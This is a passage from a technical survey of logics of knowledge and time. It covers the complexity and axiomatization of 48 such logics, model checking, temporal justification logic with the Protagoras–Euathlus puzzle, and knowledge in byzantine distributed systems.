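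This lemma is not enough to build the runs. Suppose s ≈i t, and t contains ◇q. Given an acceptable sequence s, s₁, s₂, …, the lemma yields a matching sequence from t, but q may never hold along it. For agents with perfect recall, only a finite past had to match, so we could extend it freely to fulfil every "eventually", but here the whole infinite future must match. If q can come true only when agent i's list changes in a certain way, and the list never changes that way along s, s₁, s₂, …, then no matching sequence from t will reach q.

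We therefore have to choose the sequences together. Halpern and colleagues collect the states into a **k-tree**. It has exactly one state with the empty sequence. Along with each state, it contains all the states that an agent must consider possible there, down to sequences of length k. Every other state in it comes from such a chain. One tree leads to another when each state in the first has a finite sequence of steps to a state in the second, subject to two conditions:

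- if two states are related by ≈i, agent i has the same lists in the same order along both sequences, ignoring repetitions;
- at least one state actually moves.

With clocks, every state moves exactly one step. Without them, a state can stand still while others take several steps.

Suppose a state s in the tree contains α U β. To fulfil it, we must move the whole tree until a successor of s contains β. Halpern and colleagues write a formula that describes the whole tree relative to s by combining φ_s with formulas L_i χ, where χ describes the neighboring part of the tree. They then prove a version of the until lemma for trees by induction on k, using KT4, or KT5 if agents have clocks. Fulfilling the until formulas one after another yields an infinite sequence of d-trees in which every thread is acceptable.

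The threads are the runs. Agent i's local state at time n is now the sequence of its lists from time n on, so points it cannot distinguish have the same future sequence of local states. With clocks, the state also includes the time, and a run that joins the trees at time N begins with N blank moments. These blanks are harmless because the agent need not remember the past. If agents also have perfect recall, the local state contains both the past and the future lists, and the lemma for KT2 or KT3 gives each thread a finite past.

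### The 48 logics

Four properties give 16 classes of systems. For each class, Halpern and colleagues consider three languages: two or more agents with common knowledge, two or more agents without it, and a single agent. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a formula is valid. Halpern and Vardi proved these results in the late 1980s, building partly on work by Ladner and Reif. They used the older definition of no learning, but according to Halpern and colleagues the results also hold for the newer one.

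| Properties | Classes | Several agents, with C | Several agents, without C | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither perfect recall nor no learning | 4 | EXPTIME | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| perfect recall, but not no learning | 4 | Π¹₁ | time: d + 1 exponentials | time: 2 exponentials |
| no learning, without a unique initial state | 4 | Π¹₁ | space: d exponentials | EXPSPACE |
| no learning, perfect recall, unique initial state, no clocks | 1 | Π¹₁ | Π¹₁ | EXPSPACE |
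| no learning, unique initial state, no clocks or perfect recall | 1 | co-r.e. | co-r.e. | EXPSPACE |
| no learning, clocks, unique initial state | 2 | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |

PSPACE and EXPSPACE mean that a program needs memory polynomial or exponential in the length of the formula, and EXPTIME means that it needs exponential time. An entry with d exponentials is a tower 2^(2^(…)) whose height depends on the formula's alternation depth d. **Nonelementary** means that no tower of fixed height bounds the time or memory needed for all formulas. For K_1 ¬K_2 K_1 p, the bound for perfect recall has four exponentials. With 2 at the top, that tower equals 2^65536.

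No axiom system can capture the logics whose entries are Π¹₁ or co-r.e. These are 12 of the 48 logics, 10 with common knowledge (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) and 2 without it. The 2 without common knowledge are both for two or more agents who do not learn and have a unique initial state but no clocks. Complete axioms exist for the other 36.

### Why some logics have no axioms

If a program can check whether a list of formulas is a proof in an axiom system, then a program can also go through all finite lists of formulas and print the last line of each proof. If the system is sound and complete, this second program prints exactly the valid formulas. A set whose members some program can list is **recursively enumerable**, or r.e. If the set of valid formulas is not r.e., a sound axiom system with checkable proofs cannot prove every valid formula, however many axioms it has.

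In the co-r.e. cases, a program can list the formulas that are *not* valid, but no program can list the valid ones. If both lists existed, one could decide whether a formula is valid by running both programs until it appeared in one of the lists.

The Π¹₁ cases are harder still. A Π¹₁ statement has the form "every infinite sequence of numbers has property P", where P quantifies only over individual numbers. Validity has this form because any formula that is not valid fails in a system with countably many runs, and a sequence of numbers can encode such a system. To find one, suppose φ is false at some point of a system. We start with the run that contains the point. Whenever some K_i χ is false at a point of a run we have included, we add a run with a counterexample to χ, and we continue this without end. Every formula keeps its truth value at the points of the resulting countably many runs,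 and dropping the other runs destroys none of the four properties.

In the cases marked Π¹₁, the validity problem is as hard as any Π¹₁ problem. The halting problem is much easier, since the answer depends only on whether a program stops after some finite number of steps. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide validity in these logics.

### Tiling a quarter of the plane

We can prove that a problem is this hard by encoding tilings in it. Suppose we have finitely many types of square tile with colored edges and an unlimited supply of each. We want to cover a quarter of the plane, with rows and columns numbered 0, 1, 2, …, so that touching edges have the same color. We may not rotate tiles, and tiles of one given type, w, must occur infinitely often in the bottom row. Deciding whether no such tiling exists for a given set of types is a standard example of a problem as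 hard as any Π¹₁ question.

Take two agents with clocks who do not learn, and a language with common knowledge. Each row of the tiling becomes a run, and each column a time. There is one basic fact for every type of tile, and another, e, for "this row has an even number". Let χ be the conjunction of the following conditions:

- exactly one tile is present, and e ⇔ ○e;
- if tile t is present, the next tile fits to the right of t;
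- e ⇒ L_1 ¬e, and ¬e ⇒ L_2 e;
- if e and t are true, agent 1 knows that if e is false, the tile present fits above t;
- if t is true and e is false, agent 2 knows that if e is true, the tile present fits above t.

The formula e ∧ □◇w ∧ C□χ is satisfiable exactly when the required tiling exists.

Suppose the formula is true at (r₀, n). By χ, agent 1 considers possible a run r₁ in which e is false. In r₁, agent 2 considers possible a run r₂ in which e is true, and so on. Since □χ is common knowledge, it is true at time n in all these runs. Because the agents have clocks and do not learn, an agent that cannot distinguish two runs at time n cannot distinguish them at any later time. So the conditions on vertical neighbors apply in every column, and the runs r₀, r₁, r₂, … from time n on form a tiling. By □◇w, the tile w occurs infinitely often in its bottom row.

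Conversely, given a tiling, let run r_k go through the tiles of row k. Agent 1's local state in r_k consists of the time and ⌊k/2⌋, so it cannot tell row 0 from row 1, row 2 from row 3, and so on. Agent 2's local state consists of the time and ⌊(k + 1)/2⌋, so it cannot tell row 1 from row 2, row 3 from row 4, and so on. The formula is true at (r₀, 0). These agents also have perfect recall, so the encoding covers synchronous systems with no learning, whether or not agents have perfect recall.

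Without C, a formula could impose χ only on rows within a fixed number of steps from r₀, which is why the corresponding logics without C are decidable. If agents have perfect recall but may learn, links between runs persist only into the past. The run next to r₀ may then be different at each time, so the encoding needs more care.

A unique initial state can serve the same purpose as C. At time 0 no agent can distinguish any two runs, so K_1 □χ is true then only if χ holds throughout every run. If agents also do not learn, each agent goes through the same sequence of local states in all runs. Only the timing can vary, but that is enough to make validity undecidable for two agents. With clocks the timing cannot vary, and the complexity drops to EXPSPACE.

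### Operators for the past and for alternative futures

Clocks and a unique initial state do require new axioms once formulas can refer to the past. French, van der Meyden and Reynolds (2005) give complete axioms for each property separately in *Axioms for Logics of Knowledge and Past Time*. The one axiom they add for a unique initial state is that if agent i knew α at time 0, every agent now knows that α was true at time 0.

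For clocks, they need rules of a less familiar kind. Suppose x has so far been true at exactly the even times, and agent i considers it possible that x is true now. Since i knows the time, it knows that the time is even. So for any other fact y, it knows that if y has so far been true at exactly the even times, y is true now. The rule SYNC covers all such cases:

- from α ⇒ β infer α ⇒ K_i β, provided that α and β have no basic facts in common.

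If α and β share no basic facts, α can imply β only through what it implies about the time. To prove the rule sound, suppose α is true at time n in a run r, and β is false at time n in a run r′ that agent i cannot distinguish from r at that time. French and colleagues form a new system by pairing runs. Each pair takes the basic facts in α from one run and those in β from the other, and each agent's local state is the pair of its local states in the two runs. The new system is synchronous, and at time n in the pair of r and r′, α is true and β is false. So α ⇒ β is not valid.

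A further rule, AUT, lets a proof introduce new basic facts that act as a clock that counts up to some number and then repeats a fixed cycle. No axiom or rule in the system for clocks involves both knowledge and time, although the two interact.

The assumption that time is discrete matters here, because Mikulás and colleagues show that no finite axiomatization exists for agents with perfect recall who all know the time when time may be any linear order.

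Halpern and colleagues counted another 48 logics for formulas that refer to alternative futures, and conjectured that the obvious translations of their axioms would work. Researchers have since found complete axioms for knowledge and branching time with clocks, perfect recall and unique initial states. In their semantics, "all futures" means all runs in a chosen set, which need not include every path through the possible states.

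### Checking one system

Validity concerns all systems in a class, but an engineer usually wants to know whether a formula is true in all runs of one particular system. Checking this is called **model checking**. The input is a formula and a finite description of the system's states, the possible transitions between them, and what each agent observes in each state. If agents remember only a bounded amount, there are finitely many global states. With perfect recall, a finite description generates infinitely many local states, because each sequence of observations is a different local state.

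A program can still track what one such agent knows by recording the set of states compatible with the agent's observations so far. If the description has N states, there are at most 2^N such sets. To check K_1 K_2 p, the program has to record which pairs agent 1 considers possible, each made up of a state and a set that agent 2 might have. This adds another exponential. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, attributes the nonelementary complexity to repeatedly forming sets in this way, whereas model checking for linear-time logic without knowledge is PSPACE-complete. The k-closures grew in the same way.

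For clocks and perfect recall, the cost depends on the language:

| Language | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|
| "until" and common knowledge | undecidable |
| common knowledge without "until" | PSPACE-complete |
| "until" without common knowledge | nonelementary |

For formulas with "until" but a fixed alternation depth, the exact complexity of model checking was an open problem for 20 years. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano settled it in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024). They improved the upper bounds for a branching-time logic that contains the linear-time one and proved matching lower bounds that hold even for knowledge with linear time.

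A formula has no alternation if no agent's knowledge operator occurs inside another agent's. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) proves that model checking such formulas is EXPSPACE-complete, even if they also refer to the past and set numerical time limits. Because the inner and outer operators belong to the same agent, all histories that the agent cannot distinguish agree on the inner formula, so the algorithm can replace that formula with a basic fact. This replacement fails if the inner operator belongs to agent b and the outer one to agent a, because histories that a cannot distinguish may differ in what b has observed. It remains open how the complexity grows with alternation when formulas refer to the past and set time limits.

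Other restrictions also lower the complexity of model checking. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio study formulas about the past. For k nested knowledge operators, earlier bounds had k exponentials in the size of the system. Their bound is polynomial in the size of the system for specifications they call positive, at any nesting depth, and exponential for negative ones. The formula K_1 K_2 p shows why a polynomial bound is plausible. To refute the formula, we need only three histories, where agent 1 cannot distinguish the first from the second, agent 2 cannot distinguish the second from the third, and p is false at the end of the third. A program can search for them by running three copies of the system side by side, without recording any sets.

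PSPACE is also enough if there is only one agent with perfect recall, or if all communication is by synchronous broadcast. The same holds if what agents know depends only on their current observation, or only on that and the time. These results hold even when the formulas include common knowledge. By comparison, deciding *validity* for one agent with perfect recall takes doubly exponential time.

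Model checking finite systems remains decidable under some extensions of the language. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, prove this for a logic of knowledge with past and future, to which they add an operator for "if φ had been true, ψ might have been true". They use the extended logic to state when a system is explainable. In their example, an applicant gets an offer only if the applicant's job and gender match the recruiter's preferences. The system is explainable if an applicant who gets no offer always knows of attributes that would have led to one. They compare two versions of the system, and in both the recruiter and the applicant choose at the same time. In the first, the applicant can see the recruiter's preferences afterwards and so learns why there was no offer. In the second, the preferences stay hidden, and the applicant knows only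 that some other choice would have been better. Model checking still has nonelementary complexity, because the language contains "until" and nested knowledge.

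## Justifications in place of bare knowledge

Agents that satisfy the S5 axioms are **logically omniscient**, so an agent that knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win. Weakening the axioms does not avoid this, because the truth clause for K_i has the same effect. Logical omniscience therefore misdescribes any agent that has to reason its way to a conclusion.

One response, which Fagin and colleagues describe in their 1995 book, gives each agent at each state a list of formulas it is aware of. The agent explicitly knows φ if K_i φ is true and φ is on the list. This blocks the unwanted conclusions, but the list can contain any formulas, and nothing explains why a formula is on it. Justification logic groups the listed formulas by reason, replacing K_i φ with [t]_i φ, which means that t justifies agent i's knowledge of φ. In *Temporal Justification Logic*, Bucheli,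 Ghari and Studer (2017) combined this language with ○ and U and proved the resulting logic complete over runs.

### Building reasons

A **justification term** is an expression for a reason. The simplest terms are variables x, y, …, which stand for reasons that an agent happens to have, and constants c, d, …, which stand for reasons to accept the axioms of the logic. Three operations build larger terms. The axioms that define these operations go back to Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs.

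| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| application | [t]_i(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ ([s]_i φ ⇒ [t·s]_i ψ) | a reason for an implication, applied to a reason for its premise, is a reason for its conclusion |
| sum | [t]_i φ ⇒ [t+s]_i φ and [s]_i φ ⇒ [t+s]_i φ | two reasons together justify whatever either one justifies |
| factivity | [t]_i φ ⇒ φ | only truths have justifications |
| positive introspection | [t]_i φ ⇒ [!t]_i [t]_i φ | !t is a reason to accept that t is a reason for φ |

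The logic replaces R2 with the **constant specification**, a list of which constants justify which axioms for which agents. Every formula [c]_i φ on the list counts as proved. The list may be empty, in which case no agent automatically has a reason for anything.

An earlier section proved K_i(p ∧ q) ⇒ K_i p from a tautology, R2 and K2. If c justifies the tautology, the same proof now keeps a record of itself:

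1. [c]_i((p ∧ q) ⇒ p), from the constant specification;
2. [c]_i((p ∧ q) ⇒ p) ⇒ ([x]_i(p ∧ q) ⇒ [c·x]_i p), by application;
3. [x]_i(p ∧ q) ⇒ [c·x]_i p, by modus ponens.

The term c·x shows that the agent got p by applying a logical law to x.

How far justifications solve the problem of omniscience depends on the constants. A justification logic has **internalization** if, for every formula it proves and every agent, some term justifies that formula. If such a logic proves φ ⇒ ψ, then some term t justifies the implication, and an agent with a reason x for φ has the reason t·x for ψ. The agent therefore still has a reason for every consequence of what it knows. But t contains one application for each use of modus ponens, so a long argument needs a long term. If we count only the facts an agent can justify with terms of at most a given length, the agent is no longer omniscient.

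How well a term's length measures the work of verification depends on the axioms. Bucheli and colleagues count every propositional tautology as an axiom, so a single constant can justify a tautology that would take a machine years to verify. In a system with a few simple axiom schemes, each step of the proof would add to the term's length.

The basic system of Bucheli and colleagues does not seem to have internalization. The usual proof, which goes through a derivation line by line, fails at the rule that infers ○φ from φ, because no operation turns a reason for φ into a reason for ○φ. They therefore add an operation ⋆ on constants. If c justifies an axiom, ⋆c justifies that c will always do so, ⋆⋆c justifies this in turn, and so on, for any mixture of agents. The extended system has internalization.

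### Evidence along runs

In this semantics, the states along a run need not be tuples of local states. For each agent i there is a reflexive and transitive relation ≤i, where w ≤i v means that i considers v possible at w. The new ingredient is the **evidence function** E_i. For each state w and term t, E_i(w, t) is the set of formulas for which t counts as evidence. It must satisfy five conditions:

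- if w ≤i v, then E_i(w, t) is contained in E_i(v, t);
- if [c]_i φ is in the constant specification, then φ is in E_i(w, c);
- if φ ⇒ ψ is in E_i(w, t) and φ is in E_i(w, s), then ψ is in E_i(w, t·s);
- E_i(w, s+t) contains both E_i(w, s) and E_i(w, t);
- if φ is in E_i(w, t), then [t]_i φ is in E_i(w, !t).

The formula [t]_i φ is true at (r, n) exactly when φ is in E_i(r(n), t) and φ is true at every point (r′, n′) with r(n) ≤i r′(n′). The clauses for ○ and U stay the same.

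In the six-run example, let x be the message that carries the bit, and let ∼R be the relation for the receiver R. Let x be evidence for p, the fact that the bit is 0, wherever R has received a 0, and for ¬p wherever R has received a 1. Take the smallest evidence function with these properties and an empty constant specification. At (D₀, 2), [x]_R p is true, because x is evidence for p there and p holds at both points R considers possible. K_R(p ∨ u) is also true there for any basic fact u. But no term justifies p ∨ u, because R has no reason to accept p ⇒ (p ∨ u). If we add a constant c for this tautology, c·x justifies p ∨ u.

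The second part of the clause uses the relation to rule out inconclusive evidence, since the evidence function only specifies what an agent takes to support a fact. Suppose the channel sometimes flips the bit. A received 0 may still count as evidence for p, but R now considers it possible that the bit is 1, so [x]_R p is false.

### The canonical interpreted system

To satisfy a consistent formula χ, Bucheli and colleagues use the same finite method as Halpern and colleagues. The states are atoms, built from χ's subformulas and their negations, and the runs are the acceptable sequences of atoms. The obvious way to define ≤i and E_i is by the formulas in each atom. Then φ is in E_i(Γ, t) when [t]_i φ is in Γ, and Γ ≤i Δ when Δ contains every φ for which some [t]_i φ is in Γ.

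This fails even for χ = [x]_1 p. The list consists of p, [x]_1 p and their negations. Factivity rules out [x]_1 p together with ¬p, which leaves three atoms. The table is for an empty constant specification.

| Atom | Formulas | Possible, by membership | Possible, by derivability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | p, [x]_1 p | a, b | a |
| b | p, ¬[x]_1 p | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| c | ¬p, ¬[x]_1 p | a, b, c | a, b, c |

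When possibility is defined by membership, agent 1 considers b possible at a and c possible at b, but not c at a, so the relation is not transitive. The first condition on evidence also fails, since x is evidence for p at a but not at b. There is also no evidence for [x]_1 p at a. The formula [!x]_1 [x]_1 p is not on the list, so it is not in a, and the axiom of positive introspection is false at a. The finite model for p ∧ ¬K_1 p had the same problem with transitivity. Comparing the K_1-formulas of two atoms solved it there, but this requires negative introspection, which this logic lacks.

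Bucheli and colleagues replace membership by derivability:

- φ is in E_i(Γ, t) when Γ implies [t]_i φ, that is, when the system proves that the conjunction of Γ's formulas implies it;
- Γ ≤i Δ when Δ implies every φ for which Γ implies some [t]_i φ.

An atom implies infinitely many formulas that are not on the list, and these are enough to prove the first condition on evidence and the transitivity of ≤i. Suppose Γ ≤i Δ and Γ implies [t]_i φ. Then Γ also implies [!t]_i [t]_i φ, so Δ implies [t]_i φ. This proves the first condition. Transitivity follows because every atom Θ with Δ ≤i Θ must then imply φ. Reflexivity follows from factivity.

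The proof of the truth lemma for a formula [t]_i φ on the list is short. If [t]_i φ is in Γ, then φ is in E_i(Γ, t), and every atom that i considers possible at Γ implies φ. Since φ is on the list, it belongs to those atoms, and it is true there by the induction hypothesis. Conversely, if [t]_i φ is true at Γ, then φ is in E_i(Γ, t), so Γ implies [t]_i φ and therefore contains it. Completeness follows for every constant specification. According to Bucheli and colleagues, earlier completeness proofs for justification logics with possible-worlds models used infinitely many states. The new model has finitely many states, but E_i still assigns sets of formulas to infinitely many terms.

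Later papers vary the definition of E_i. Ghari (2018), in *Linear Temporal Justification Logics with Past Operators*, extends each atom to a full maximal consistent set and uses membership in that set. As written, this does not define E_i, because an atom has many extensions, and some extensions of a contain [y]_1 p while others do not. Ghari (2021), in *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications*, counts t as evidence for φ only if [t]_i φ belongs to every extension of the atom, which is equivalent to [t]_i φ being derivable from the atom.

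The truth lemma needed no counterpart to the existence lemma, because [t]_i ψ is already false if t is not evidence for ψ. The 2018 paper by Ghari uses this to remove the relations. Its models consist of a single run, and [t]_i φ is true at a point when φ is true there and belongs to the evidence set. The logic is complete for these models too, so the same formulas are valid with or without other runs. In this language, then, ¬[t]_i φ does not indicate that i is uncertain about φ. Other runs still matter when one describes a particular system, such as the channel that flips bits.

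### What the equivalence relations would add

An earlier sketch, Bucheli (2015), in *Some Notes on Temporal Justification Logic*, stays closer to ordinary interpreted systems and keeps local states and the relations ∼i. Knowledge is of the S5 kind, with a further operation and axiom for what an agent lacks a reason for:

¬[t]_i φ ⇒ [?t]_i ¬[t]_i φ.

Here ?t is a reason to accept that t does not justify φ. The matching condition on the evidence function is that if φ is not in the evidence set of t, then ¬[t]_i φ is in the evidence set of ?t.

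That condition alone does not make the axiom valid. Even when t is evidence for φ, [t]_i φ is false if φ is false at some point that i cannot rule out, and nothing then guarantees that ¬[t]_i φ is in the evidence set of ?t. Bucheli therefore requires **strong evidence**, meaning that [t]_i φ is true whenever φ is in the evidence set of t. This makes evidence always conclusive, so it no longer fits our description of the channel that flips bits, where a received 0 is evidence for p without proving it.

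Bucheli proved this system sound and left its completeness open. Strong evidence is hard to establish in the finite model. In an infinite canonical model, it follows from the truth lemma, which covers all formulas. In the finite model built from atoms, the lemma covers only the formulas on the list, but the evidence sets contain others. Bucheli and colleagues avoided the problem by moving to reflexive and transitive relations, which need no strong evidence, and listed the S5 version as their first open question.

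With ≤i in place of ∼i, agents no longer have reasons for their own lack of reasons, and the relation no longer follows from what the agents record. Ghari points out that the states can still be tuples of local states, with ≤i relating each local state of i to those it considers possible. But ≤i must then be specified separately, whereas a description of the system already determines ∼i. In the three-atom example, agent 1 considers a possible at b but not b at a, so no assignment of local states could make this relation sameness of local state. The semantics is to that extent less grounded, in the sense Sergot used when arguing for interpreted systems.

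### Whether a reason lasts

Nothing so far connects an agent's reasons at one time with its reasons at another. The simplest connection would be [t]_i φ ⇒ ○[t]_i φ, meaning that an agent that has a reason still has it at the next moment. This is too strong, because it yields [t]_i φ ⇒ □[t]_i φ by induction, and then [t]_i φ ⇒ □φ by factivity. For example, if an agent had a reason to accept that the light is off, the light would stay off forever.

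The better principles include the time in the formula. The table uses words to name the new operations, where Bucheli and Ghari use arrows. As before, ⊖φ means that there was a previous moment and φ was true then.

| In symbols | In words | Counterpart for K_i |
|---|---|---|
| [t]_i □φ ⇒ □[keep(t)]_i φ | a reason to accept that φ always holds yields a reason for φ at every later time | KT1 |
| [t]_i ○φ ⇒ ○[carry(t)]_i φ | a reason to accept that φ holds next becomes a reason for φ | KT2 |
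| ⊖[t]_i φ ⇒ [recall(t)]_i ⊖φ | a reason for φ becomes a reason to accept that φ did hold | ⊖K_i φ ⇒ K_i ⊖φ |
| ○[t]_i φ ⇒ [foresee(t)]_i ○φ | a reason that the agent will have for φ already justifies that φ holds next | KT5 |
| □[t]_i φ ⇒ [extend(t)]_i □φ | a reason that always justifies φ justifies that φ always holds | □K_i φ ⇒ K_i □φ |

The first three describe agents that remember. Bucheli doubts the fourth, which implies "some form of premonition". In the six-run example, the fourth fails for the receiver at the start of D₀, as KT5 did, because the message that will justify p has not yet arrived.

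The last principle is the most interesting, because reasons may make it more plausible than its counterpart for bare knowledge. A guard who looks at a door every hour may always know that it is locked without ever knowing that it always will be, since each look is a new reason. The version with terms requires the same reason to work at all times, and Bucheli finds this version easier to accept. But this defence depends on how finely we distinguish reasons. If x stands for "I have just looked at the door", then x justifies "the door is locked" at every hour, and the principle gives the guard a reason to believe that nobody will ever unlock it. The principle is safe only if a term names a particular piece of evidence, such as a proof, and not a type of evidence.

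Ghari's 2018 paper adds past operators to the language and proves that the basic logic remains complete. Each run must now start at an atom without a predecessor, because ¬⊖*true* has to hold at time 0 and nowhere else. By the axioms, every atom contains a formula expressing that there was a first moment. A version of the until lemma for "since" then gives a finite path back from any atom to one without a predecessor. The run starts there and continues as an acceptable sequence.

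Ghari also states completeness theorems for the principles in the table. For single-run models, they cover any selection that leaves out the last principle. For models with relations between runs, they cover ten selections, including the second and third principles together. Models for this pair must satisfy a form of perfect recall: if r(n) ≤i r′(n′) and n > 0, then r(n−1) ≤i r′(n′−1).

The proofs of these theorems seem to have a gap. They assign a maximal consistent set to each moment and assume that whenever ○φ is in one set, φ is in the following one. Neighboring atoms guarantee this only for each pair separately. Take the second principle and the formula

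[x]_i ○○p ∧ ◇¬[carry(carry(x))]_i p.

If i has x as a reason for ○○p now, then it has carry(x) as a reason for ○p one step later, and carry(carry(x)) as a reason for p one step after that. The list of subformulas does not contain [carry(x)]_i ○p, so no atom records the intermediate reason. A run can therefore start with an atom containing [x]_i ○○p and, after two permitted steps, reach an atom containing ¬[carry(carry(x))]_i p. Either the evidence function violates the principle on this run or the truth lemma fails. A longer list of formulas would probably repair the proof, as it did for agents with perfect recall. The completeness of the basic logic does not depend on this step.

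The evidence condition for the extend(t) principle has infinitely many premises, one about t for each later moment, so they cannot all be verified in an atom at one moment. Ghari solves this by putting □[t]_i φ on the list whenever [extend(t)]_i □φ is on it. If an atom does not contain [extend(t)]_i □φ, it does not contain □[t]_i φ either, and because runs are acceptable sequences, [t]_i φ then fails at some later moment. The proof also changes application so that t·s records the premise used, which makes it possible to read off the finitely many simpler claims behind a compound reason from that reason and its conclusion.

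### When reasoning takes time

In the application axiom, the agent has the reason t·s for ψ at the same moment as the reasons t and s. This is omniscience again, one step at a time. Bucheli and colleagues wondered what would happen if each operation took one tick, so that positive introspection, for example, became

[t]_i φ ⇒ ○[!t]_i [t]_i φ.

Ghari showed that this goes wrong. By factivity, [!t]_i [t]_i φ implies [t]_i φ, so the new axiom gives [t]_i φ ⇒ ○[t]_i φ, the principle that makes every justified fact permanent. The remedy, which Studer suggested, is to let the later reason concern the earlier moment:

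- [t]_i(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ ([s]_i φ ⇒ ○[t·s]_i ⊖ψ);
- [t]_i φ ⇒ ○[!t]_i ⊖[t]_i φ.

Once the agent has drawn the conclusion, it has a reason to accept that ψ was true when it started reasoning. Ghari treats sums in the same way and gives a semantics for which the resulting logic is complete.

Ghari proposes a more realistic variant in which a conclusion comes at some unspecified later time instead of immediately. In this variant, [t]_i φ implies that [!t]_i [t]_i φ is false now and will eventually be true. If the logic keeps factivity, no agent can ever have a reason for anything. Suppose [t]_i φ is true. Then [!t]_i [t]_i φ is true at some later time, and by factivity [t]_i φ is true at that time too. But the axiom then implies that [!t]_i [t]_i φ is false at that time, which is a contradiction. An operator for the past seems necessary here as well.

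The most obvious use of a logic of reasons over runs, analyzing messages, is also unfinished. Bucheli and colleagues consider the principle [t]_i φ ⇒ ◇[sent(t)]_j φ, where sent(t) is the evidence agent j has after i sends t to j. The principle assumes that the channel is reliable and that φ still holds when the message arrives. It is false in L₀, where the message never arrives. Their second open question was how to formalize the standard message protocols in this language.

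### Protagoras and Euathlus

Reasons can also support obligations. The 2021 paper by Ghari adds formulas [t]^O_i φ, which mean that t is a reason why φ is obligatory for agent i. Obligations can go unfulfilled, so factivity does not apply to them. Instead, one axiom rules out the same reason making both φ and ¬φ obligatory. Different reasons may conflict. For example, I may have to meet Mary because I promised her, and have to stay away because I promised my wife. Normative reasons have no sum. If they did, such conflicts would be impossible, because the sum of the two promises would be a single reason for both φ and ¬φ.

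Ghari applies the logic to an ancient puzzle. Protagoras taught Euathlus on the understanding that Euathlus would pay after winning his first court case. Euathlus took no cases, and Protagoras sued him for the fee. Protagoras argued that he would get the money either way. If Protagoras won, the verdict would require Euathlus to pay, and if Protagoras lost, Euathlus would have won his first case and would owe the fee under the agreement. Euathlus replied that he would not have to pay either way. If Euathlus won, the verdict would free him from paying, and if he lost, he would not yet have won a case.

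Let f be the fact that Euathlus has won his first case, w that Protagoras wins the suit, and m that Euathlus pays. The reason a is the agreement, and v and v′ are the verdicts for Protagoras and for Euathlus. The premises are:

- at all times, f ⇔ [a]^O_e m;
- at the time of the verdict, f ⇔ ¬w, w ⇒ [v]^O_e m, and ¬w ⇒ ¬[v′]^O_e m.

If we erase the reasons and write Om for "Euathlus ought to pay", the premises contradict each other whatever the court decides. If w is true, so is Om, hence f, hence ¬w. If w is false, f is true, and hence Om, but the last premise gives ¬Om. With the reasons in place, Protagoras's argument proves [v]^O_e m ∨ [a]^O_e m, and Euathlus's argument proves ¬[a]^O_e m ∨ ¬[v′]^O_e m. These conclusions are compatible, and Ghari constructs a system in which all the premises are true. If Protagoras wins, the verdict obliges Euathlus to pay and the agreement does not. If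 Protagoras loses, the agreement obliges Euathlus to pay and the verdict does not.

This removes the contradiction but does not quite settle the dispute. Euathlus has some reason to pay in both cases, so Protagoras is right if "he must pay" means that some reason obliges him. Euathlus can resist only by claiming that a verdict in his favor cancels the agreement. But the premise ¬[v′]^O_e m means only that the verdict gives him no reason to pay, and the logic cannot express that one reason overrides another.

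Ghari's second version is more precise about time. The obligation begins on the day after the case and lasts until Euathlus pays. The clause that he owes nothing *until* he wins can be read in two ways. If "until" is the operator U, the agreement implies that he will win a case one day. If it is a weaker "unless", he may never win, so he can finish his lessons, stay out of court and never owe anything. Ghari suggests that Protagoras may have had the first reading in mind when he agreed to teach without a fee, and Euathlus the second.

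## Knowledge when agents can malfunction

In all the systems so far, an agent's record of what it saw and did was accurate. A channel could lose a message or flip a bit, but if R recorded a 0, a 0 had arrived. A **byzantine** agent may fail in any way. It may depart from its protocol, tell different agents different things, record messages that never arrived, and remember actions it never took. Early work on knowledge in faulty systems covered only milder faults, such as crashes and lost messages.

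Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, describe byzantine agents by runs. An agent's local state is its history, a list of the actions and events it has recorded, and it has no clock. The environment's state is an accurate list of everything that has happened. Two kinds of fault can make these lists disagree:

- In a *fake event*, the agent records something that did not happen, exactly as it would have recorded the real event.
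- In a *faulty action*, the agent does one thing and records another. Either of these can be nothing, so an agent may send a message without recording it, or record a message that it never sent.

The environment causes all faults, whether the agent is broken or malicious. The basic fact correct_i is true at a point if agent i has had no fault up to then, so an agent that becomes faulty stays faulty. At most f agents become faulty in any run, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

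### The brain in a vat

Philosophers imagine a brain in a vat that receives signals just like those of an ordinary life. Fruzsa (2024), in *Agents' Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, proves that no byzantine agent can rule out being in this position. The proof changes a run in a way that the agent cannot notice.

Take any run r, any time t > 0 and any agent i. Let r′ start from the same global state as r, and change every round before t as follows:

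1. Replace each real event that i perceived by its fake counterpart.
2. Replace each action of i by a faulty one, in which i does nothing but records the action.
3. Let no other agent do or perceive anything.

Agent i records the same things in r′ as in r, so its local state at time t is the same in both. But in r′, i has been faulty since the first round, the other agents are still in their initial states, and nothing that i remembers has happened.

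It remains to check that r′ is a run of the system. This requires that the environment can replace i's real events with any faults, keep the other agents idle until t, and extend any finite beginning to a complete run. The environment also deletes every real receipt of a message that nobody sent, but this does not affect r′ because all its receipts are fake.

In step 3 we can also give some of the other agents a fault that leaves no trace in their histories. It follows that if f ≥ 1, agent i never knows after time 0

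- that an event or action really occurred;
- that it is itself correct;
- that some other agent is faulty.

If f ≥ 2, it never knows that another agent is correct either, because r′ can make that agent faulty along with i.

An agent still knows any fact that depends only on its own history, such as that it has a record of a certain message, and any fact that holds in every run. It also knows that it is faulty if its history contains an action that its protocol did not allow at that moment. With f = 1, it then knows that all the other agents are correct.

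*The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) proves that the construction still works when agents have perfectly synchronized clocks. Such an agent can work out how many rounds have passed, but only by assuming that it is itself correct.

### Belief and hope

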